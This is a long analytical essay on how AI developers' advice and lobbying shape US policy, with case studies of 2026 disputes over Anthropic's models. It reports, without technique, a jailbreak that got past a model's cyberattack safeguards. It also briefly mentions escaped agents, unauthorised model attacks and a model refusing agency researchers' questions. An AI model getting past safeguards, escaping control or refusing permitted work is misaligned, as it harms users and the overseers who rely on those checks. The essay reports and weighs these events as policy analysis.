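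Experts in 15 of the 17 interviews named agenda-setting, in which companies steer which problems and solutions officials consider, as an important channel of influence. Experts named advocacy, such as private meetings and dinners, in 13 interviews and influence over academic research in ten. In nine, they named information management, in which a company withholds unwelcome facts or releases only flattering ones. In seven, they named the status of technology executives and engineers. One interviewee from a European think tank thought some elected officials echoed executives' views because they wanted to be close to "the cool tech CEO". Another expert said companies promoted the people who build AI as the only ones who understood its risks.

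These two accounts of status bear on whether officials respond to knowledge or to the person who has it. An engineer who builds models knows more about them than most people, so some deference is reasonable. Deference stops being reasonable when it extends to labour markets or China, or when the famous person giving the advice has never worked on a model.

Wei and colleagues chose their interviewees for their expertise and availability, not at random. They looked for a range of backgrounds and political views, but contacted nobody then employed by a developer of general-purpose AI. The interviewees could describe how company lobbying looked to them, but had less to say about why companies did it. The researchers also showed them a table of possible channels, which may have prompted some answers. Experts mentioned agenda-setting in 15 of the 17 interviews, but that count doesn't measure how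 often agenda-setting works.

The interviews also predate the disputes and voluntary agreements of 2026. At the time, most interviewees did not think industry had captured American AI policy, although many worried about how much influence it had. They also disagreed about what the policy should achieve, naming 14 goals between them, from preventing harm to keeping the country competitive. A rule that serves one of these goals may look like capture to someone who cares about another.

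*Big AI's Regulatory Capture* (Birhane, Angius and colleagues, 2026) is more critical of the industry. Seven experts met weekly for ten months and used earlier research and news reports to list 27 mechanisms of capture, including lobbying, private meetings and speculative studies. The researchers then found 249 instances of these mechanisms in 100 news articles.

The 100 articles came from two samples. The researchers drew 25 at random from a set that the experts had compiled because it dealt with regulation and capture. They sampled the other 75 from Reuters reports with relevant titles, published around the time of three international AI summits. Lobbying appeared in about ten of the first 25 articles (40%) and about two of the other 75 (3%). The revolving door, through which people move between government and industry, appeared in 24% and 5%. Because the samples differ so much, the combined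 totals mostly reflect how many articles the researchers took from each.

Identifying a mechanism also took judgment. Two people read each article separately, and they recorded exactly the same mechanisms in only 21 of the 100. In 35 they had none in common. They then discussed every disagreement until they agreed on a final list. This makes the results more considered but doesn't show that another team would reach the same ones. Many of the instances also weren't advice, since one of the most common mechanisms, for example, was ignoring existing law.

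Neither the interviews nor the articles can show how often advice changed a decision. That would require a record of all the advice, including the advice officials rejected, and an estimate of what they would have done without it. Suppose a company makes 100 requests and officials grant 40, of which they would have granted 35 anyway. The company changed five decisions, but a reporter who covered all 40 could easily credit it with every one. Reporting can also understate a company's influence. If a company persuades a senator's staff never to draft a bill, there may be no decision to report. Birhane and colleagues say they don't try to measure the extent of capture, and Wei and colleagues warn readers not to conclude that it has already happened.

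### Posts for industry figures

An executive with a formal advisory post has ongoing access to officials and sometimes must give advice in public. The rules vary widely with the kind of post.

In April 2024 the US Department of Homeland Security created an Artificial Intelligence Safety and Security Board to advise it on the use of AI in critical infrastructure. Thirteen of the 22 founding members ran companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft, Google and Nvidia. The others included academics, civil rights leaders and elected officials. The board lasted until January 2025, when the new administration ended all memberships of the department's advisory committees.

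The Federal Advisory Committee Act of 1972 is the main law on such bodies. It lets agencies set up committees when outside input would help them make decisions, according to the AI Now Institute's *I. Establishing a Regulatory Perimeter*. A committee's membership must be "fairly balanced" in its points of view, and the appointing authority must guard against inappropriate influence by special interests. Meetings and papers are normally open to the public. But the act doesn't specify what proportion of seats would be balanced, and some courts have held that they have no standard for deciding. President Biden's executive order had the Homeland Security board set up under another law, which allows the secretary to exempt a committee from the act.

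In June 2025, the US Army commissioned four technology executives as lieutenant colonels in the Army Reserve to advise it part-time. They were Shyam Sankar of Palantir, Andrew Bosworth of Meta, Kevin Weil of OpenAI and Bob McGrew, formerly OpenAI's chief research officer. Officers must follow federal ethics rules, which can bar them from decisions about their employers' contracts. But the requirement for balanced membership applies only to advisory committees, so the Army did not have to commission a critic of military AI alongside them. Even an officer who takes no part in contract decisions may lead the Army to see its problems as his industry does.

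The most important post at the end of 2026 is a seat on the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology, which can have up to 24 members. Its current members, who include the heads of Meta and Nvidia, are to write the report on AI risk that the president's task force wants. David Sacks, who runs the task force's risk study, has accused Anthropic of seeking regulatory capture.

Conflict-of-interest law may do little to limit what advisory committee members contribute to a report on AI risk. A federal criminal statute bars government employees, including many part-time advisers, from working on a matter that affects their own finances, but only if the matter concerns particular parties or an identifiable group, such as a single industry. The statute might therefore cover a recommendation about licences for frontier models but not a general study of AI risk. The government can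 also grant a committee member a waiver if the need for the person's services outweighs the potential conflict. Mark Zuckerberg, whose fortune depends on Meta, could therefore help write a report on the dangers of AI without breaking the law.

The report could still be right. Most members' companies would suffer if AI caused a catastrophe, and some members understand the technology very well. But if the members all favour light regulation, a unanimous finding that the risks are small would be weak evidence. Dissenting opinions and a list of the evidence the council received would help readers judge the report.

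### The case for hearing developers

*Law Proofing the Future* (2026) gives the usual argument for keeping companies at a distance: policymakers who recognise their own ignorance turn to experts, and in AI these are mostly dominant companies with interests of their own. The obvious reply is that excluding developers would exclude the best-informed witnesses, so officials would have to rely on published papers and finished products, and would learn of a dangerous model later than they do now. Wei and colleagues accept much of this reply, calling some industry participation inevitable and desirable, especially when it gives regulators technical expertise and a better view of what companies are doing.

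A former congressional staffer described in an interview how the same person can give both useful and self-serving advice. A cryptocurrency exchange had hired former senior officials who had worked on preventing cybercrime, and they appeared as its witnesses at a hearing. They helped members but also made points that suited the company. If they had been excluded, the committee would have lost that help.

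Concerns about capture can support either more or less regulation. Most of Wei's interviewees feared that industry influence would make rules too weak, and only three discussed companies using rules against competitors. The R Street Institute, a think tank, worries more about that second danger, in which established companies favour rules that raise their rivals' costs. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) cites the risk of capture as an argument against a central government regulator. An official who hears a claim of capture therefore has to ask which rule the company wants and what that rule would do.

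The reply is a strong argument for hearing developers as witnesses, but a much weaker one for giving them seats on the body that writes the findings. A council could question Meta's engineers for a week, ask for their test results and write its report without Meta's chief executive. It would lose little technical information, though it might lose some cooperation, since executives may be more forthcoming with a body they belong to.

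### Comparing remedies

Wei and colleagues put the most emphasis on building expertise inside government and civil society. An official who understands a test can notice when a company has left out the number of runs and ask for it, an ability that no disclosure rule provides. But experts are expensive, and many of those who know frontier AI have worked for a developer or would like to. Wei and colleagues also report that outside organisations, including companies, have funded some technical staff in government. One former congressional staffer said that technical expertise in congressional offices sometimes made the most extreme regulation less likely. This could mean that the experts had spotted unworkable ideas or that they had brought the industry's assumptions with them.

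Publishing advice is cheaper and lets people outside government do some of the checking. A register of meetings shows who met officials, but not what they said. One of Wei's interviewees drew on European records to say that 77% of senior European Commission officials' registered meetings on AI in 2023 were with industry. Most of the experts interviewed doubted that transparency would be enough to curb industry's influence. Publishing the advice itself would do more than a register. If an agency published each forecast with its date and probability, rivals and academics could dispute it at once, and officials could score its accuracy later. The agency could keep the supporting test results confidential where they contained trade secrets or instructions for an attack. Some advisers would become more guarded, so the agency would have to weigh that loss of candour against the benefit of being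 able to check the advice afterwards.

Giving other groups earlier access would deal with agenda-setting, which neither of these remedies addresses very well. By the time an agency publishes a draft, it has already decided what the problem is. An interviewee at a European think tank thought the period before drafting might be the most important because it determines what the draft looks like. The interviewee also thought the most powerful companies could be more involved in that period than others. Inviting civil society groups at that stage would slow the work down, and they would still lack the developers' data.

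The study of senators' former staff by Blanes i Vidal and colleagues gives some support to cooling-off periods, which stop people from lobbying for some time after they leave office. A connection is valuable only while the politician stays in power, so a delay destroys part of what a client would pay for. The study suggests that such rules could make lobbying much less attractive to departing officials. A similar wait for people who leave a frontier developer to join the government would do much more harm. Their knowledge of unreleased models also loses value with time, and after two years most of it would concern models that the public had already used and replaced. A government that wants their knowledge would do better to hire them at once, require them to sell their shares, and keep them away from decisions about their old employer.

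## Four disputes of 2026 over developers' advice

In 2026 the Trump administration banned federal agencies from using Anthropic's products, acted on the company's warning about a new model, forced it to withdraw two models and rejected its call to slow AI development. Anthropic knew its own systems equally well throughout the year, but its standing with officials varied by month and department. The year is therefore a rough test of whether officials respond to a developer's knowledge or to their opinion of the developer, although much else changed at the same time.

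### The Pentagon and Anthropic

American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude, Anthropic's model, since 2024. In July 2025 the Pentagon awarded the company an agreement worth up to $200 million. The terms of use for the Pentagon had always barred mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. That autumn the Pentagon, which the administration calls the Department of War, asked Anthropic to drop every restriction and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but kept the two on surveillance and autonomous warfare. The fullest account of what followed is the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), which quotes emails between Amodei and Emil Michael, the under secretary who negotiated for the Pentagon. The judge ruled mostly for Anthropic, but the facts in this account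 were largely undisputed.

Amodei was giving technical advice and refusing a sale at the same time. His clearest advice concerned weapons that choose and attack targets with no person involved. In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, Amodei (2026) wrote on 26 February that today's frontier systems are not reliable enough for such weapons, though he thought the weapons might one day prove critical to national defence. This is a judgment about present models that tests could show to be wrong. His case against mass surveillance was mostly legal and moral. He wrote that the government can buy records of Americans' movements and web browsing without a warrant, and that AI can assemble them into a picture of anyone's life. In his emails to Michael, he also raised a technical worry, that Claude might collect more information about Americans than its user intended.

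The Pentagon could have agreed that Claude was unfit for autonomous weapons, resolved not to use it for them, and still objected to Anthropic's refusal because it wanted a contract that left the decision to its own officers. Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, seems to have taken a similar position when he met Amodei on 24 February. He called Claude's capabilities "exquisite" and Anthropic's concerns "understandable", and said nothing about the models being unsafe or insecure, but he objected to a supplier having a veto. He also said that the Pentagon had many other vendors, none of which had ever raised such concerns. Their silence was weak evidence that their models were reliable, because a vendor that wants the contract has a reason to keep quiet even if its model isn't good enough.

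The Pentagon could check Amodei's claim itself. The Pentagon and outside cloud companies test each new Claude model on prompts that imitate real work before the Pentagon approves it for use, and Anthropic neither runs nor supervises those tests. Testing can reveal an unreliable model quickly, since one that errs once in 100 decisions has a 95% chance of making a mistake within the first 300. But to be 95% confident that a model picks a wrong target less than once in 10,000 decisions, testers would need about 30,000 decisions in a row without an error. Amodei wrote that he had offered to work with the Pentagon on making the systems more reliable, and that it had not accepted.

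Anthropic could have lost or gained from making the weapons claim. A seller that calls its own product inadequate risks losing the sale, which is normally a reason to believe it. But a reputation for caution may attract other customers, and Michael accused the company of using the negotiations for publicity. Neither motive is much evidence for or against the claim itself.

At the end of the meeting, Hegseth gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept all lawful uses. If the company refused, he would declare it a supply chain risk, or might instead invoke the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without the limits. Amodei publicly refused on the 26th. Fortune (2026) reported Anthropic's complaint that the Pentagon's latest wording had made "virtually no progress" on either limit. The next afternoon, more than an hour before the deadline, Trump told every federal agency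 to stop using Anthropic's technology. Hegseth then announced the designation and barred military contractors from any commercial dealings with the company. Several agencies cut off Claude that day or early the following week.

The Pentagon wrote down its reasons afterwards, in a four-page memo dated 2 March. In it, Michael argued that Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behaviour during a military operation, and that the model might contain backdoors. In court, the government no longer disputed that Anthropic can't reach a model once the Pentagon has installed it, and conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other AI model whose workings are hard to inspect. The government's remaining argument was that it could no longer trust Anthropic, partly because of the company's hostility in the press. Yet on 4 March, the day after Hegseth signed the formal designation, Michael sent Amodei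 new contract language and wrote that they were "very close".

The two sides also disagreed about what Anthropic had asked for. Michael maintained that it wanted a role in approving operations. He later explained that he was referring to a December 2025 meeting at which Anthropic's leaders had said the Pentagon would have to call them in real time for an exception to one of the two limits. A general could see that arrangement as a veto even if the supplier saw it as flexibility. The judge found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any restriction on operations beyond the two limits.

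Hegseth had made the designations under two laws, so Anthropic sued in two courts. In April three judges of the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, refused to suspend one of the designations while the case continued. In their order, reproduced in The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026), they wrote that Anthropic's refusal had prompted the designation. The final rulings came within a month of each other and reached opposite results.

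| | District court in California, 27 August | D.C. Circuit, 25 September |
|---|---|---|
| Law | A 2010 defence procurement provision | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
| Whose conduct can create the risk | An "adversary" | "Any person" |
| Why the Pentagon acted | To punish Anthropic for criticising the government | Anthropic refused a contract term |
| Result | Designation unlawful and permanently blocked | Exclusion upheld, 2–1 |

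The appeals court didn't need to find that Anthropic meant any harm. Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* (2026) explains that, in the majority's view, the way Anthropic trains Claude could constrain military operations even if the company did nothing further to the model. Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) reports that the majority relied on evidence that Claude had refused to answer questions from researchers at one agency and that Anthropic had asserted that a possible operation would break its terms of use. The Pentagon feared that people would die if the model refused to cooperate during an operation.

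The judge in California had considered what appear to be the same two episodes and gave them little weight. In one, the agency was the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which had been using the ordinary commercial version of Claude, and Anthropic had worked promptly to fix the problem. In the other, an unnamed Anthropic executive had questioned a use of the technology in conversation with a software vendor. Nobody recorded whether the executive's doubt was technical, legal or moral. Amodei told the Pentagon before the designation that he had no objection to the use.

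Both sides were in a sense arguing about reliability. Amodei warned that Claude might attack the wrong target, while the Pentagon feared that it might decline to help attack a valid target. Tests before deployment could have helped assess both risks. The judge in California noted that the government's record contained no discussion of why such tests would fail to catch hidden biases or drift in the model's behaviour.

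A contract dispute alone doesn't explain why Hegseth tried to stop defence contractors from buying Anthropic's products for work unrelated to the military. Anger at the company's public criticism explains that better, and so does a wish to show other suppliers the consequences of refusing. The Pentagon did have some reason to see only a contract dispute, because Hegseth had ordered "any lawful use" language into every contract for AI services in January, so the demand applied to all suppliers. But the buyer in such a dispute normally goes elsewhere, as Amodei had offered to help the Pentagon do. More than one of these motives could have been at work. The Pentagon could have acted on any of them without thinking that Amodei was wrong about autonomous weapons, and I have found no sign that it thought he was.

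On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. A week later, seventeen former national security officials supported the request, arguing that the decision had come before the reasons for it and that companies would hesitate to adopt safeguards the Pentagon might dislike (MeriTalk, *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement*). On 18 November, the government opposed a rehearing (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expected the full court to grant the request because it had reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018.

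### Mythos Preview and the banks

On 2 March Scott Bessent, the Treasury secretary, announced that his department was ending all use of Anthropic's products. On 7 April, the day Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, he and Jerome Powell, then chair of the Federal Reserve, called the heads of large banks to the Treasury at short notice to pass on a warning about the model. Fox News, citing Bloomberg, reported that the chief executives of Goldman Sachs, Citigroup and Morgan Stanley attended, and that the two officials wanted to make sure the banks were ready for the risks from the model.

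Anthropic briefed senior officials at several agencies before letting anyone outside the company use Mythos. It then gave access to about 50 organisations through Project Glasswing, a programme for finding and fixing flaws before attackers could exploit them. It named only a few of these organisations, including JPMorgan Chase, Amazon, Apple and Google.

The warning was easier to check than a forecast. If a model finds a flaw in a bank's software, the bank's engineers can confirm it without trusting Anthropic. Government and independent testers could measure the model's skill, and UK AISI's results soon confirmed part of the company's claim. But on 7 April, a bank that hadn't yet used Mythos could not tell how many flaws the model would find in its systems. The officials who called the meeting could not tell either, unless another agency had told them.

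The Federal Reserve could not find out for itself because, as CNBC's *The Fed rang the alarm about Anthropic's Mythos AI* (2026) reported, it lacked access to Mythos for at least three months after the meeting. Powell's successor, Kevin Warsh, told the Senate on 15 July that he was still asking for access to Mythos and other new models for the Fed and other institutions. "We are not the deciders as to who has access," he said. By then, Anthropic had added more than 150 organisations in 15 countries to the programme. It is unclear whether the Fed has since gained access.

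At least one of the largest banks the Fed supervises could test its own software with Mythos, while the Fed could not. The Fed therefore had to ask the banks or Anthropic how serious the problem was, and a bank that has found many weaknesses in its systems may be reluctant to tell its supervisor about all of them. The Fed also has its own systems to defend. Two other agencies, the National Security Agency and NASA, began using Mythos around mid-April, according to news reports cited by the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California.

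Several things could explain the gap. Anthropic may have prioritized companies whose software is most widely used. Someone in the administration may have controlled which agencies got the model, which would fit Warsh's remark about the deciders. Or Fed officials may have been wary of a company that the president had told federal agencies to drop. CNBC's account doesn't establish the reason, since the Fed declined to comment and Anthropic did not immediately respond.

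Warsh did have a link to Anthropic's staff through a task force on productivity and jobs, which the Fed set up in July to assess AI's economic effects. FedScoop (2026) reported that its three members were the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen, a Microsoft executive and a professor who is also a researcher at Anthropic, and that Warsh had to answer questions about their financial stakes in AI. Having an Anthropic researcher on the task force did not enable the Fed to run Mythos on its own software.

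Bessent acted on a warning from a company his own department had just stopped using. He may have concluded, reasonably, that the dispute over military contracts had no bearing on whether Mythos could find flaws in software. The company was also holding back a product it could have sold widely, which made its warning more credible, although the restriction brought good publicity that offset some of the lost sales. Officials may also have had secret confirmation from their own testers.

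Officials could have had good reason to call the meeting with the bank chiefs even if they thought Anthropic was probably exaggerating. Suppose a hurried review of the banks' defences would cost them $50 million in total, and a successful attack would cost $10 billion. The review would be worth the money if it had more than a 0.5% chance of preventing the attack. The meeting is therefore good evidence that Anthropic could get a hearing while out of favour, but weaker evidence that officials believed its warning.

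The warning seems to have helped the company's standing outside the Pentagon. On 17 April Amodei met senior White House officials to discuss working together on Mythos. At his Senate nomination hearing four days later, Warsh said that the Fed should be forward-looking about such models, according to FedScoop's *Fed needs to be proactive on cyber risks from AI models* (2026). The Pentagon did not change its position. After Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, indicated that Anthropic and Trump were "in tune", Michael replied that the company was still a supply chain risk, FedScoop reported.

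### The Fable 5 jailbreak

On 3 June Bessent told Senator Mark Warner at a Senate Finance Committee hearing that Trump's new executive order on AI, whose cyber provisions were voluntary, struck a very good balance between innovation and safety. Nine days later the government used compulsory powers against Anthropic.

On 9 June, Anthropic released Fable 5, a version of its Mythos-class models for the general public with safeguards against use in cyberattacks. *The week that changed AI* (Nolan, 2026) describes how researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, tested the model that week and found a jailbreak. They believed it let users get past the safeguards to information useful in an attack. Amazon promptly told Anthropic.

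On 11 June Andy Jassy, Amazon's chief executive, mentioned the finding to White House officials during a call about something else. They encouraged him to tell Bessent. He told Bessent about the jailbreak the same day, but stressed that he was worried about the cyber capabilities of all developers' frontier models. This account comes from two people familiar with Amazon, which has a reason to present its role as accidental and even-handed.

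On Friday 12 June the administration demanded that Anthropic fix the flaw or take the models off the market, and the Commerce Department gave it 90 minutes. By that evening the government had imposed strict export controls that barred foreign nationals from using the models. Under American export rules, giving a technology to a foreign national can count as exporting it even when nothing leaves the country. A company that employs foreigners and can't be sure of its users' nationality has trouble obeying such an order without switching the model off. Anthropic took the order as an effective ban and withdrew Fable 5 and Mythos 5. According to Nolan, the government had never before intervened so explicitly to limit the release of a frontier model.

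| Speaker | Technical access | Standing with government | Interest | Claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy | His researchers had tested Fable 5 | Direct calls with the White House and the Treasury secretary | Investor in Anthropic and user of its models | Users can bypass Fable 5's safeguards, and other developers' models are a worry too |
| Anthropic | Complete | Out of favour at the Pentagon, working with other agencies on Mythos | Sales and a planned stock market listing | The jailbreak was less serious than the response implied |
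| Outside security experts | The public model, until its withdrawal | Varied | Varied | The severity was in dispute |

A careful official who considered Amazon's interests would take Jassy seriously, because bad news about Anthropic's best model lowers the value of Amazon's investment. But Amazon also runs computer systems that attackers would like to break into and sells its own AI services, so it isn't obvious that the warning hurt the company on balance. Jassy was well connected, but he was passing on his researchers' work, and an engineer on the testing team could probably have answered more of Bessent's questions.

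A person familiar with Anthropic told Fortune that the government's demand that Friday came without any earlier sign that it saw the export of Fable as a threat to national security. The government may have regarded a jailbreak in a model this capable as reason enough to act at once. Anthropic had repeatedly said that models of this class were too dangerous for general release, and had justified releasing Fable by pointing to its safeguards. If those safeguards had failed, an official who believed Anthropic's earlier warnings had reason to be alarmed.

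Anthropic and outside security experts disputed how serious the flaw was, and officials could have checked. What a user gained by bypassing the safeguards matters more than whether they could be bypassed. A tester could have repeated Amazon's method and compared the answers with what public models and search engines already gave. If the answers were no more useful to an attacker, the flaw was embarrassing for Anthropic but posed little danger to others. If they gave an unskilled person the model's full ability to find and exploit flaws, the government's haste made sense. The controls came about a day after Jassy's call to Bessent, which left little time for a careful comparison.

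The controls also didn't match the advice. Jassy had reported a specific flaw in one model and a general concern about all of them, and the government acted against one company. One possible reason is the quarrel with the Pentagon, which Nolan reports had deepened hostility towards Anthropic among technology policy officials. The government also treated OpenAI's Mythos-like model less rigorously that month, which fits this explanation. But the government had specific evidence only about Fable, and officials can't order a company to fix a flaw that nobody has found. National security agencies were also uneasy that Anthropic was giving Mythos to more and more companies. Separating these explanations would require finding an equally serious jailbreak in a favoured company's equally capable model and seeing whether Commerce gave that company 90 minutes.

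Lutnick soon let Anthropic restore Mythos to a group of "trusted partners", and on 30 June, 18 days after imposing the controls, the government lifted them entirely. Officials may have done so because Anthropic had fixed the flaw to the government's satisfaction, because they had come to see the flaw as less serious, or because pressure from customers and foreign governments had become too great. An official who knew the reason could judge whether to react as strongly to the next such call.

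### The September calls to slow down

Anthropic's fourth dispute with the administration was about the whole industry. Besides accepting embedded evaluators, Amodei proposed in his essay of 12 September, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, that developers coordinate on the pace of progress and that countries cooperate. The news agency ANI reported that Sam Altman agreed on the need to pace the frontier and that Elon Musk posted "Dario is right".

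Amodei was forecasting that AI would soon become hard to control and recommending what to do about it, which is a different kind of advice from reporting that a model can find flaws in software. Officials could check some of the evidence behind the forecast, such as that summer's incidents with escaped agents, but not how dangerous the models of 2028 would be. The Associated Press' *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) cites his 2025 estimate of a one-in-four chance that AI's future goes "really, really badly", an estimate that no single outcome can prove wrong.

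The administration said no within days. David Sacks told CBS News that the fears were "becoming a panic", and *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe* (CBS News, 2026) reports his view that safety is the developers' responsibility. Axios reported that by 14 September Trump had rejected guardrails and said that the only one AI needed was a strong and smart president. On 15 September, Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) reported that Congress had no consensus on guardrails.

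Sacks had been making a sharper charge for about a year, that Anthropic spreads fear to capture its regulators. By this argument, frightening forecasts lead to rules, and rules bring costs, such as lawyers, audits and reports, that aren't much lower for small companies. If these come to $20 million a year, a company with $20 billion in revenue loses 0.1% of it, while a startup with $50 million loses 40%. The large company can therefore gain from a rule that costs it money. A slowdown could protect the leaders even better by making it harder for anyone to catch up. A company that warns its product may be too powerful to control is also advertising the product's power to customers.

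When Sacks first made the charge in October 2025, Anthropic replied that startups were among its most important customers and that harming them would make no sense. It also pointed to the rules it had supported. The California law it backed reserves its heaviest duties for the largest developers, so those duties would not apply to the startup in the example. This is the best part of the reply, because anyone can check in the law's text whom it covers.

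The companies can also point to sacrifices they have made out of caution. Amodei wrote in February that Anthropic had given up several hundred million dollars in revenue by refusing to serve firms linked to the Chinese Communist Party. That figure comes from the company, and the decision concerned China more than the dangers of AI. OpenAI's cuts in August to the computing power for its most capable models are more relevant, because a company only pretending to be afraid would have preferred to keep training at full speed. But the cuts followed an embarrassing breach, and OpenAI might have made them to protect itself from lawsuits.

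Support from Altman and Musk weakens the version of the charge in which a slowdown helps only the leading company, since its rivals should then oppose one. But all the large developers could still gain at the expense of newcomers, and the support doesn't weaken that version. Sacks is not a neutral judge either, since venture capitalists do well when startups can enter a market cheaply.

Even if Sacks is right about the motive, the forecast could be correct, and officials should still give a biased warning some weight. The accusation matters more for the recommendations. An official who suspects that Amodei wants to keep competitors out should examine who would have to slow down, who would decide, and whether a newcomer could still get permission to train a large model.

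Trump may not have been judging the forecast. The Associated Press reports that he regards AI as vital to competition with other countries and to the American stock market. He might refuse to slow down on those grounds even if he fully accepted Amodei's estimate of the danger.

On 29 September Trump accepted a less demanding measure, signing the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with the heads of Nvidia and the five leading American developers. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and oversight by company boards. The accord did not rule out later regulation, but Trump encouraged "self-policing". A few days later, CBS News reported, he announced the Super Intelligence Force.

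Besides hiring auditors, the companies agreed on 3 December to meet other deadlines, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). By 31 December they are to form internal safety teams and announce a process for making sure that their models don't get into computer systems in unexpected ways. By 31 January 2027 they are to have minimum standards for their internal controls, and they will aim to have an independent committee of the board review compliance by then. None of these commitments limits how fast a company may improve its models, which was the main subject of Amodei's essay. The accord is closest to the essay in its provisions for outside scrutiny, though the companies hire the auditors themselves.

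That week the government also had to respond to a technical warning from developers. OpenAI and Anthropic had disclosed discoveries that bear on cryptography, the mathematics that protects bank transfers and private messages. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) report in *The strongest AI bills yet* that the National Security Agency urged "immediate" action to upgrade cryptographic standards. At the meeting on 3 December, the task force and the companies repeated the government's assessment that the discoveries posed no "immediate and widespread threat". The two statements are compatible, because replacing cryptography across an economy takes years and has to begin before the danger arrives. But a bank could cite the agency's advice to justify a large budget, or the government's assessment to justify doing nothing until 2028.

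### Congress between September and December

Congress moved further towards the developers' position than the White House did. According to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026), the Democrats won both chambers in November, with at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate. Members of both parties started an AI Safety and Innovation Caucus, which plans to draw on contacts in industry, government and the intelligence services to work out the causes of AI incidents. The caucus could give developers' engineers another regular way to reach lawmakers.

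By early December there were three serious bills on frontier AI. Hashim and colleagues explain that all three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, provide for evaluations of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. They differ in who tests the models and how much developers must obey.

| Bill | Who tests | Main power |
|---|---|---|
| SAFE AI Act (discussion draft) | Government evaluators inside the companies | Block releases, and set limits on how fast capabilities grow |
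| MONITOR Act | Independent organisations | License advanced models before release |
| FRONTIER Act (revised) | Independent organisations | Block dangerous models, with no binding federal safety standards |

The SAFE AI Act looks much like Amodei's essay. Its evaluators would work inside the companies, and it is the first bill to address pacing directly. The regulator could limit the growth of models' capabilities or the resources developers put into building them, and could in effect ban fully automated AI research. Researchers had proposed outside evaluation long before, so the resemblance doesn't show that legislators got the ideas from Amodei. The bill also goes beyond anything he had offered voluntarily, because it would make developers liable for unintended actions their models take against third parties. Most of its measures would take effect only after 18 months. If the length of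 task that models can complete keeps doubling every four months, it will grow about 23-fold in that time.

Causes other than the companies' advice could fully explain the change in Congress. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) cites an exit poll in which 56% of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote. In a September poll, 64% of Americans thought AI was developing too fast. Voters had seen models carry out unauthorised attacks, and many were angry about data centres near their homes. Legislators would therefore have had good political reasons to sponsor a bill even if they had never heard of Amodei's essay.

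Some politicians now believe the companies' warnings while distrusting the companies. Senator Bernie Sanders, who wants a permanent ban on superintelligence, argued on the Senate floor that many of the world's most knowledgeable people say we cannot control the technology. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, pointed out that the companies are telling the government there is a good chance human life ends if they succeed. Both men treat the warnings as an admission by people with every reason to be reassuring, and both draw a conclusion that no developer has asked for. Sacks treats the warnings in the opposite way.

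Distrust can also spread from one executive to others. After hearings in early December about Nvidia's chips and its chief executive's relationship with a suspected Chinese spy, Senator Elizabeth Warren called the company an example of how technology billionaires can't reliably police themselves. Because Nvidia is a chipmaker, the affair is not evidence of whether OpenAI's test results are accurate. It is more relevant to the accord, which Nvidia signed and which depends on companies keeping promises that nobody enforces.

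No bill had passed by early December, and legislators still disagreed about whether federal law should override state law. A Democratic Congress will also need Trump's signature or enough Republican votes to override his veto.

### What four cases can show about standing

Good standing with the government was neither necessary nor sufficient for a developer to influence it. Anthropic was out of favour in April, but the Treasury still acted on its warning. In September Altman and Musk had better relations with the White House than Amodei did, but their support for pacing did not persuade Trump. These cases rule out only the claim that standing alone determines a developer's influence.

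The cases can't show how much standing matters, because in none of them did officials hear the same claim from two developers who differed only in standing. Jassy and Amodei differed in what they said as well as in how officials regarded them. Anthropic lost its standing by refusing the Pentagon's terms, and that refusal may also have changed what officials thought of its motives, or what the company wanted from officials.

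The burden of following the advice explains the four outcomes at least as well as the advisers' standing does. On this reading, officials took advice when the burden fell on someone else. Amodei's advice on weapons would have limited the Pentagon's own freedom, and the Pentagon rejected the limits. The Treasury needed only an afternoon to call in the bank chiefs. The export controls were expensive, but Anthropic and its customers bore most of the expense. Pacing the whole industry might have hurt the stock market, and Trump preferred an accord that placed very little burden on him.

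I wouldn't put much weight on that pattern either. A trait unrelated to the outcomes, and equally likely to be present or absent in each case, will match all four by chance one time in 16. Anyone who tries 16 such explanations should expect one to fit. These disputes also made the front pages, while a developer with good standing may have most of its influence in private meetings that don't make the news.

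The Pentagon case is the most useful of the four for this question because the lawsuits forced the government to produce its emails and memos. These show that the formal reasons came after the announcement and that the Pentagon never seriously contested the technical advice. The only accounts of the April and June calls are news reports, based mostly on unnamed sources. The notes that Bessent's staff made before he called in the bank chiefs, and again after Jassy's call, would show whether they discussed Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon and whether anyone asked for a test.

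## Former employees and outside scientists

Over about four weeks in September 2026, officials heard much the same warning from current executives, a researcher who had just resigned, two people who had left their companies years earlier, and several outside evaluators. All of them said that developers were starting to automate AI research and might lose control of the result.

### What leaving changes

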